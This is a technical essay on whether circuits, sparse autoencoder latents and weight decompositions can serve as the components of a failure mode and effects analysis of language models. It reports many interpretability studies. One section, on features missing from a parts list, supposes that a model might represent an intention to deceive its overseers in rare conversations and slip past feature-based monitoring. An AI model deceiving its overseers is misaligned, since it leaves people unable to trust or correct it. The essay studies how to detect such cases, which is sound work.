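Yavuz's other experiment shows how ablation can mislead an analyst. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons were supplying a signal that the model needed but that stayed nearly constant whichever capital the question was about. An analyst who relied on the first test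 might have wrongly entered "recalls that Paris is the capital of France" in the function column.

### Whether different circuits do the same work

These differences would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether they were in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so that after seeing A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. They made four sets of prompts from words of different frequency, plus a mixed set. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each set with fresh samples of words, which gave 75 circuits in total.

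The circuits differed. In the largest model, the average overlap between circuits for different frequencies was 0.37, and even for a single frequency, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three runs. But edges that ACDC selected for just one set of words helped with the other sets 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. In the four larger models, the edges selected for at least three of the five sets performed almost as well as a full circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism.

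Another experiment tested whether the method could detect two mechanisms. Small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another, and separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although a large pretrained model may separate its mechanisms less cleanly. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

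In the largest model, however, circuits found with common words were right only 71.7 per cent of the time on rare words, while circuits found with rare words scored 92.1 per cent on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger, but an engineer would hesitate to call two parts interchangeable if one failed so much more often. The scores also depend heavily on what counts as part of a circuit. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five sets by up to 85 percentage points.

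### When two analysts file their findings

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two analysts who used circuits for this purpose would file the same statement. Mahale used GPT-2 small, again on the task of choosing between two names, and varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the measure of success, the size threshold and the prompt wording. All the settings came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the work was spread.

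The "flip rate" is the chance that two of these combinations lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

N is the number of combinations, and n is the number that led to a given statement. If six of ten analysts said "early layers" and four said "late layers", F would be 1 − (30 + 12) ÷ 90 = 0.53. Mahale's F was 0.73. The most common statement, that the behaviour was in early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of combinations, and the next most common, that it was in late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. Mahale proposes filing a statement only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses support it, or 95 per cent under a stricter standard.

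Part of the disagreement came from comparing circuits that ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27 per cent. Random circuits of matching size gave 38 per cent, so the discovered circuits did contain some information about which parts of the model perform the task. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential single choice, still left a flip rate of 59 per cent. The study covers one model and one task, and these rates could be quite different for other models or tasks.

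Mahale also rejects the idea that the circuits are interchangeable samples of one mechanism. In 60 per cent of cases, two circuits agreed on whether the model got an example right, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa is 0 when two circuits agree no more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 when they always agree. The circuits had similar accuracy but were right on different examples.

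This does not necessarily contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who reported agreement on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in the four larger Pythia models. Those circuits had average accuracies of 88 to 96 per cent. If two circuits are each right 88 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79 per cent of examples. At 96 per cent accuracy, they will agree on 92 per cent. The reported agreement is therefore close to what unrelated errors would produce, and it does not show that the Pythia circuits failed on the same examples.

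An experiment on the intact models gives better support for a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues transplanted internal activations from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplant at least 94 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model handles both kinds of word in the same way, but it does not show which edges belong to the mechanism.

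The studies also differ in design, since Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the words, whereas Mahale varied the method. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and circuits at the least accurate sizes did little better than guessing. But weak circuits cannot fully explain the low kappa, because it stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where the circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time. Both studies may be correct if a model has one mechanism and circuit discovery returns rough copies of it that each make different errors. Those differences would still be a problem for an FMEA, which is mostly about the cases that go wrong.

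### Dividing a machine in several ways

Engineers also divide machines in more than one way. A hardware FMEA of the compressor has a row for the relay, and a functional FMEA has a row for "stop when too hot", but engineers don't take this to mean that the compressor has no parts. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar defence of circuits, that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts what the network does and helps people control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and predict the same results.

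The comparison would hold only if each list covered the whole network. Both of the compressor's worksheets cover the whole machine, but a circuit includes only part of a network. Chen and colleagues' first circuit leaves out more than 96 per cent of the edges, including nearly all of the second circuit, so a worksheet based on it would have no row for most of what the second analyst considers important.

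An analyst would also need a way to translate between the lists. The compressor's drawings show that the relay listed in one worksheet helps perform the function "stop when too hot" listed in the other. For two circuits, the analyst would have to show, for example, which edges in each mark the repeated name. If one list treats a neuron as an OR gate and the other treats it as an AND gate, no translation will reconcile them.

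For FMEA, it matters most that the two worksheets predict the same effect from the same fault. An analyst could test this by breaking an edge in the intact model and comparing the result with both predictions. Good scores on ordinary prompts are a poor substitute, since two descriptions that match while the model works normally can still diverge once part of it breaks. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to ablate several circuits to find out whether a model has independent pathways for the same task.

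These conditions are easier to meet if the analyst describes the mechanism more abstractly instead of defining it by its edges. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest that an explanation may remain stable at a higher level while the individual components change. The row for a Pythia model might then read "copy the word that followed the earlier occurrence" and list the edges that most searches find as the mechanism's approximate boundary. This row would resemble one in a functional FMEA, but the analyst could no longer trace a failure to a particular head.

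Even that row depends on the assumption that the model performs the task in one way. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant remained faithful on another. In only 43 of 136 pairs was each variant's circuit faithful on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The compressor's engineer knows its operating phases in advance, but an analyst of a language model would have to discover the model's phases.

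## Whether learned features can serve as units

A circuit made of neurons inherits their main problem as components, which is that a single neuron may respond to unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. An analyst could not assign that neuron a single function, and listing four unrelated functions would lead to four unrelated lists of failure modes. For this reason, many interpretability researchers turned from single neurons to features, which are directions in a network's activations that each represent one property of the input.

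### Why neurons mix unrelated things

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers the explanation that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition, if it tolerates some overlap between them. Two numbers can keep only two features completely separate, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

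The pentagon also shows how superposition makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If one feature is present with strength 1, a later layer that measures activity along a neighbour's direction will get 0.31 even when the neighbour is absent. The layer can filter out a signal that weak. But if the features on both sides of an absent one are present with strength 1, the result is 0.62, which is harder to filter out. Superposition therefore works best for rare features, which seldom occur together.

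A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If language models use these directions to represent features, a feature need not line up with any neuron, and most neurons will respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their results apply to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a neuron responding to unrelated things does not prove superposition.

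### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first, in the hope of recovering its features. It has two steps:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂, by adding up one direction for each active latent in proportion to its value. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to reduce

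loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using many latents, often the sum of their values, and λ sets its weight. A variant called TopK has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the SAE's dictionary has a latent for "blue" with direction (1, 0), one for "square" with direction (0, 1), and one for "blue square" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild (3, 4) as 3 × blue + 4 × square, or as 5 × blue square. Both have zero error, so the loss is just λ times the sum of the latents, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5. Training therefore favours the merged latent, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

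### Unique, complete and atomic

The blue square example comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which uses three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder (SAE) might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent each coloured shape. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

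Uniqueness corresponds to the agreed boundary that FMEA requires. It also matters for stability, because a list that changes with every new dictionary cannot carry over to the next version of a model. Completeness applies to the whole worksheet, and a developer needs it to argue that no part is missing. Atomicity matters less, since an engineer can list a camera module in one row and break it down on a lower-level worksheet. A canonical set of latents would still need stated functions and traceable effects.

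Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching" SAEs together. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction. If it got worse, the stitched SAE was representing the same thing twice, and the new latent had to replace its counterparts. If it improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. The larger of these two SAEs had 657 latents with no close match in the smaller one.

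To test whether learned features can be broken down further, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions in the first one's dictionary. It approximated each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein.

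Latents share these parts, so the parts do not form the kind of hierarchy that an FMEA uses. In the model of Luttermann and colleagues, a component belongs to at most one larger component. If each of 49,152 latents draws on about four meta-latents, the average meta-latent is part of about 85 latents. A fault in the "famous people" meta-latent would affect the row for Einstein and presumably dozens of others.

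### A case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that latents merge and split because SAEs have too few latents or may use too few at once. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few atomic features. They prove that if the strengths of those features vary freely enough, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. In the blue square example, the merged latent can rebuild (3, 4) alone but needs a second latent to rebuild (4, 3), so it no longer saves a latent once colour and shape vary independently.

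A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has features. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained one will still recover feature i, at least approximately, if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here p_i is the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and C is a constant. T(m) is the sum of p_i over all features except the m most common, where m is the number of latents. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

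They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Some broad features also reappeared after splitting. For example, a latent for the prefix "a" split into latents for "ab", "ap" and other prefixes in medium-sized SAEs, then reappeared in the largest.

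This is good evidence that some features are more than by-products of one training run. It is not enough to draw up a parts list, because about 30 per cent of the directions did not persist and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the activations inside a model that generates text.

### Training the same SAE twice

Two analysts could use the same model, data and dictionary size and still get different latents, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets those weights. They paired the latents from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too, where 1 means the same direction.

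Two training runs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their latents. For smaller SAEs trained on a Pythia model, two runs shared 42 per cent, and about 35 per cent of latents appeared in just one of nine runs. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with the number of latents in the SAE.

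Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and got a more encouraging result. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The figure may be higher partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions. The unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

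Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided that region differently. Entering the whole region as one unit would make a single row cover more than half of the layer, because the region's effective size is about 60 per cent of the available dimensions.

An analyst cannot tell from reconstruction error whether the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has stabilised. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched. After 50 million, 29 per cent did.

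### Clear labels for random directions

Researchers cannot check the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents.

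When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while the others still found almost none.

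Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on real activations with baselines in which some weights stayed random. One baseline kept its initial random decoder directions, and another kept its random encoder. A third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These are the results for a common SAE design on Gemma 2 2B.

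| Measure | Trained SAE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: a language model predicts from a latent's description which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Probing: a single latent identifies a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: changing latents moves Paris to Japan, say, but leaves its people speaking French | 0.72 | 0.73 |

TopK's advantage did not carry over to this test, where its baselines were again competitive. The table slightly overstates the baselines' performance because no single baseline did best on every measure. The one with fixed decoder directions did best on probing, and the one with slightly adjustable directions did best on the other measures. Across all the models and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov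 and colleagues see their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders, a related tool that imitates a layer's computation.

The partly random SAEs also had latents with clear meanings, including one for words that express kindness. An analyst filling in the function column for a clearly labeled latent therefore still needs separate evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

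### Latents that miss their cue

A label describes the texts that activate a latent, but the latent may not activate on other texts of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that activated it, then counted how many of the new texts also activated it.

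Of 1,347 latents with clear meanings, most responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 of those to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain these failures. In a blind test, people judged 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its usual ones, compared with 83 per cent for genuine examples. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so a larger dictionary may include more features but detect each one less reliably.

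Suppose a latent labelled "harmful requests" is inactive on a harmful request. This matches the failure mode "failing to operate when required" in the military checklist, but it is less clear whether the model or the SAE has failed. The model may have missed the harm, or it may have represented the harm in a way that the SAE assigned to a different latent. For instance, a latent for mathematics can be inactive on a page of algebra because a more specific latent for algebra is active instead.

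A sparse autoencoder (SAE) measures the model and is usually not part of its computation. Similarly, a sticking pressure gauge belongs in a compressor's FMEA worksheet only if someone relies on the gauge. If a company uses one of the SAE's latents to block harmful requests, that latent becomes a component with an assigned function, and its sensitivity is a useful measure of how often it fails to detect such requests.

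Zhang and Wang (2026) ask in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* whether a whole dictionary could supply "atomic interpretable units". Such a dictionary would have no duplicates, no missing concepts, one concept per latent, no unused latents, and only a few latents active at once. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs. To test for one concept per latent, they gave a language model a description of the latent and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly each activated the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

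The ranking was right 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of latents that accounted for the most activation, and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. The gap is small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. But an analyst would want the most influential rows to be the clearest, and these were slightly less clear. In the median SAE, these latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

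Near-duplicates can be hard to spot because they may be active at different times. In one SAE, Zhang and Wang found a latent for the word "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet adding either direction to the model's activations raised the logit of the same next word, "aim", by 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other. An analyst who relied on the labels would give these latents different functions, even though their effects might suggest the same one.

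### Choosing units for a purpose

Features may be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and pick whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a practical way to divide up activations and do not claim that the model "truly" uses them.

This is acceptable in FMEA for some purposes. Two analysts can agree on a boundary by adopting the same published SAE, much as they would work from the same edition of a drawing. They can then assign a function to each latent that matters for their task, such as monitoring for harmful requests or for features that researchers have linked to misaligned personas, and test each latent by ablating it.

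But the analysts' agreement would apply only to that version of the model. The next version would need a new SAE, and the analysts would have to check which of the old rows still applied. A worksheet covering a whole model would also be very long. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and an SAE of the size that Korznikov and colleagues used has 73,728 latents, so one SAE per layer would give about 1.9 million latents, each needing at least one row.

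The analysts could make the list complete in a formal sense by adding a row for whatever the SAE fails to rebuild:

x = x̂ + error

If the SAE explains 85 per cent of the variance, the error row accounts for the other 15 per cent. The worksheet then covers every activation, but nobody can state a function for the error row or list its failure modes, just as nobody could for a row labelled "other parts" in the compressor's worksheet.

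### The feature that has no row

Paulo and Belrose quote a more ambitious aim from Elhage and colleagues, which was to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With such a list, a developer might be able to support a claim as strong as "this model will never lie". For that purpose, a missing latent is worse than a badly labelled one, because a reviewer can test a wrong entry but has nothing to test when the entry is missing.

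The missing features are also likely to be the rare ones. Suppose leaving out a feature adds 1 to the reconstruction error whenever the feature is present. This adds 0.01 to the average loss if the feature is present on one token in a hundred, but only 0.000001 if it is present on one token in a million, so giving the rarer feature a latent would barely reduce the loss. Peng and colleagues are much more hopeful about SAEs than Korznikov and colleagues, but both found that SAEs recover common features first. Rare latents are also the least tested, since Tian and colleagues left out any with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens.

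A failure that rarely matters can still deserve a row in an FMEA, like the relay's welded contacts. A model might represent an intention to deceive its overseers in one conversation in a million. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, which tend to be rare, have little effect on predictions, but they averaged this effect over ordinary text. The average would hardly change if one of those latents determined what the model did in that one-in-a-million conversation.

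A developer can improve the odds that an SAE learns a deception feature by training it on text likely to bring out deception, because the odds depend on how common the feature is in the SAE's own training data. To choose that text, though, the developer must already suspect deception and have some idea of when it occurs, which would be unnecessary with a complete parts list.

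## Whether the weights divide into components

An SAE learns from a sample of activations, so it can easily miss a rare feature. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights, which are the same for every input, into pieces that add up to the original weights. If the sum is exact, the list of pieces covers the whole network, just as the compressor's drawings show all its parts.

The pieces are simple. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. The simplest useful kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it consists of just two vectors, V and U. For an input x, its output is

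output = (V · x) × U

V · x measures how far the input x extends along V, and the piece multiplies U by that amount. Suppose V is (0.6, 0.8) and U is (1, −1). The input (3, 4) gives V · x = 5, so the output is (5, −5). The input (4, −3) gives 0, so deleting the piece would not change the network's output for that input. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that are unnecessary on most inputs.

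### Three versions of the method

Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component was a complete set of weights, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. Users also had to guess how many components each input needed. The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered, but gradients measure the response to tiny changes and can poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

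Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents, and tested their importance by removing random amounts of them. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some on which the first version had failed.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the stochastic method on GPT-2 small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. They also noticed that so few sentences leave most of the network idle, and the decomposition can add new computation to the idle part instead of describing what was already there. An analyst's worksheet would then describe a different network from the one being analyzed.

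Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. They used the resulting method, VPD ("adversarial parameter decomposition"), to split almost all the weight matrices of a small language model.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C subcomponents and a remainder:

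W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exact. C can be larger than the number of rows or columns, which lets VPD separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

A second network, the causal importance function, takes the model's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a value g at each position in the text. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent is necessary there, and 0 means that removing or weakening it should leave the model's output unchanged. Δ always gets 0. In an FMEA, this function would fill in the "operating phase" column. The function's stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model under study, so that column would depend on a larger and equally opaque network.

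VPD tests the values of g by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask, m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays, while if g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value in that range. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The model runs with the masked weights, and VPD measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's.

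In stochastic ablation, VPD draws each r at random. In adversarial ablation, it adjusts the r values step by step to increase the divergence. Random draws alone are too weak a test, because they can miss a rare combination that causes a large divergence.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
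|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence under the worst masks that the search finds | Make unused subcomponents removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Divergence under random masks | Keep ordinary combinations accurate and stop training from stalling early |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 | Use few subcomponents at a time |
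| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each subcomponent's total use s weighted by log₂(1 + s) | Break up subcomponents that do several jobs |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | Leave almost nothing outside the subcomponents |

The frequency loss is included because a rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs. If a piece does each job 500 times in a batch of text, splitting it in two leaves the importance loss unchanged at 1,000 uses. The frequency loss falls from 1,000 × log₂(1,001) (about 9,970) to 2 × 500 × log₂(501) (about 8,970), so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that any of these losses is the best choice.

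### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

Suppose subcomponent A adds 4 to the logit of a word and subcomponent B subtracts 4. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests removing all the supposedly unused subcomponents together could label both as unused, and an analyst would enter "no effect" for the failure of either. But losing A alone lowers the logit by 4, which cuts the word's odds by a factor of about 55. VPD also tests masks that remove only one of the two, so it has to mark both as important.

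VPD's test covers removing subcomponents in any combination, including removing just one, which the single-failure rule requires. It therefore suits FMEA better than the usual circuit test, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once.

A fake decomposition could pass the weaker test. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate component for every training input, tuned to give the right output on that input and labelled unused on all others. With the others removed, each component perfectly reproduces the model's output on its own input, although none has anything to do with how the model works. Testing with partial masks would reveal the fake, because switching some of the other components back on would spoil the output.

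The difference is large in practice. After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents reproduce this answer with all the others removed, and raise its probability to 0.895. They form two paths, one that carries the information that a princess is female and one that detects the verb. But when the adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to bring back, the probability fell below 0.0005. Requiring robustness against the adversary produced a list of 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. A worksheet based on the list of six would have left out most of these subcomponents.

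### Results on a small language model

The model has 67 million weights in four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents to divide among 24 matrices, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD used 9,972 of the subcomponents, and an average of 205 of these, about 2 per cent, were active at each position in the text.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that it had used when it predicted equally well.

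| Weights in use | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents perform nearly as well as the whole model, but the ones that VPD marks as needed at each position perform noticeably worse on their own. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the typical probability of the right token falls from about 6.7 to 5.3 per cent. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training.

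The adversarial results are worse. The divergence from the original was 0.83 when the adversary took 20 steps to choose masks for the unused subcomponents, 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. At 0.83, the altered model gives the tokens that the original expected a bit less than half their former probability, on a geometric average. At 25.3, their probability falls by a factor of tens of billions. Some combinations of supposedly unused subcomponents therefore have a very large effect on the output, and the claim that they can be removed in any combination is false if taken literally.

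It may be unreasonable to require that a network's output survive the removal of any combination of unused mechanisms. In a network with superposition, idle mechanisms add a little noise to the output. If 1,000 of them each add or subtract 0.01 at random, the total is usually around 0.3. An adversary that removes only the ones that subtract leaves about 500 that add, for a total of 5. The decomposition then fails the test, even though the network was never using any of these mechanisms in the ordinary sense. Bushnaq and colleagues made such attacks harder by having the adversary use the same masks for every text in an evaluation batch, but they still think their decomposition should be much more robust than it is. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and they suggest requiring the decomposition to survive the removals somebody might realistically perform.

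By that standard, the figures undermine single-failure rows less than they seem to, because no plausible single fault resembles a search over thousands of masks. But the figures do show that an analyst can't infer from a thousand rows marked "no effect" that the thousand failures would be harmless together.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The model's handling of brackets provides two rows with measured effects. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing one subcomponent in the fourth layer lowers this to 0.158, removing one in the third layer lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The failure mode is fairly specific, because the model still closes the bracket but uses the wrong kind of closing mark, such as a round bracket.

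The two single failures also predict the joint failure. In log-odds, the separate removals lower the score by 1.86 and 1.32. If these effects add, the probability after both removals should be 0.048, almost exactly what Bushnaq and colleagues measured. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, later heads made up for most of the loss of the name movers. One pair on one prompt is very weak evidence.

A harder test is to predict what a change to the weights will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly at all on other colons. They left its read direction V alone and replaced its write direction U with one that raises the logit of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, as intended.

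Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method for lightly retraining a model. LoRA with 10 examples disturbed the text near an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit in both places. They call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The edit is good evidence that, for at least one row, somebody can infer a subcomponent's role from the tokens that activate it and predict what would happen if it wrote the wrong thing. For FMEA, this matters more than whether LoRA did better.

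### The size of the worksheet

With one failure mode for each subcomponent in use, the worksheet would have 9,972 rows. An analyst who spent a minute on each row would need about 166 hours, or about four working weeks. Applying all seven entries in the military checklist to each subcomponent would raise the total to about 70,000 rows. Aircraft programmes manage comparable worksheets, and a computer could measure many of the effects.

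Pairs are another matter:

9,972 × 9,971 ÷ 2 = 49,715,406

At one minute per pair, that would take about 95 years without a break. If the unused subcomponents were removable, an analyst could ignore most of these pairs at any one position, because the 205 active subcomponents form only 20,910 pairs. But a different set is active at the next position, and the adversarial results undermine the assumption that unused subcomponents can be removed.

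These figures are for a model with about 28 million weights outside its token matrices. Nobody knows whether the number of subcomponents grows in proportion to model size. If it does, a model a thousand times larger would need about 10 million rows for single failures and 50 trillion for pairs. The count also depends on the method. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used a rival method to split GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, more than eleven times the number that VPD started with for a model about a third of the size.

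### Decomposing one behaviour at a time

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the task by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs. They train the decomposition on two streams of text. On the target text, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output by themselves. On the other text, each matrix also has a remainder, which holds any mechanism that the target text never uses.

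Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to the same four-layer model, with CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, as the target. The method returned 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition. Those subcomponents form about 1.3 million pairs, which a computer could work through. When they removed single subcomponents specific to CSS, the model got worse at CSS and stayed the same on other languages.

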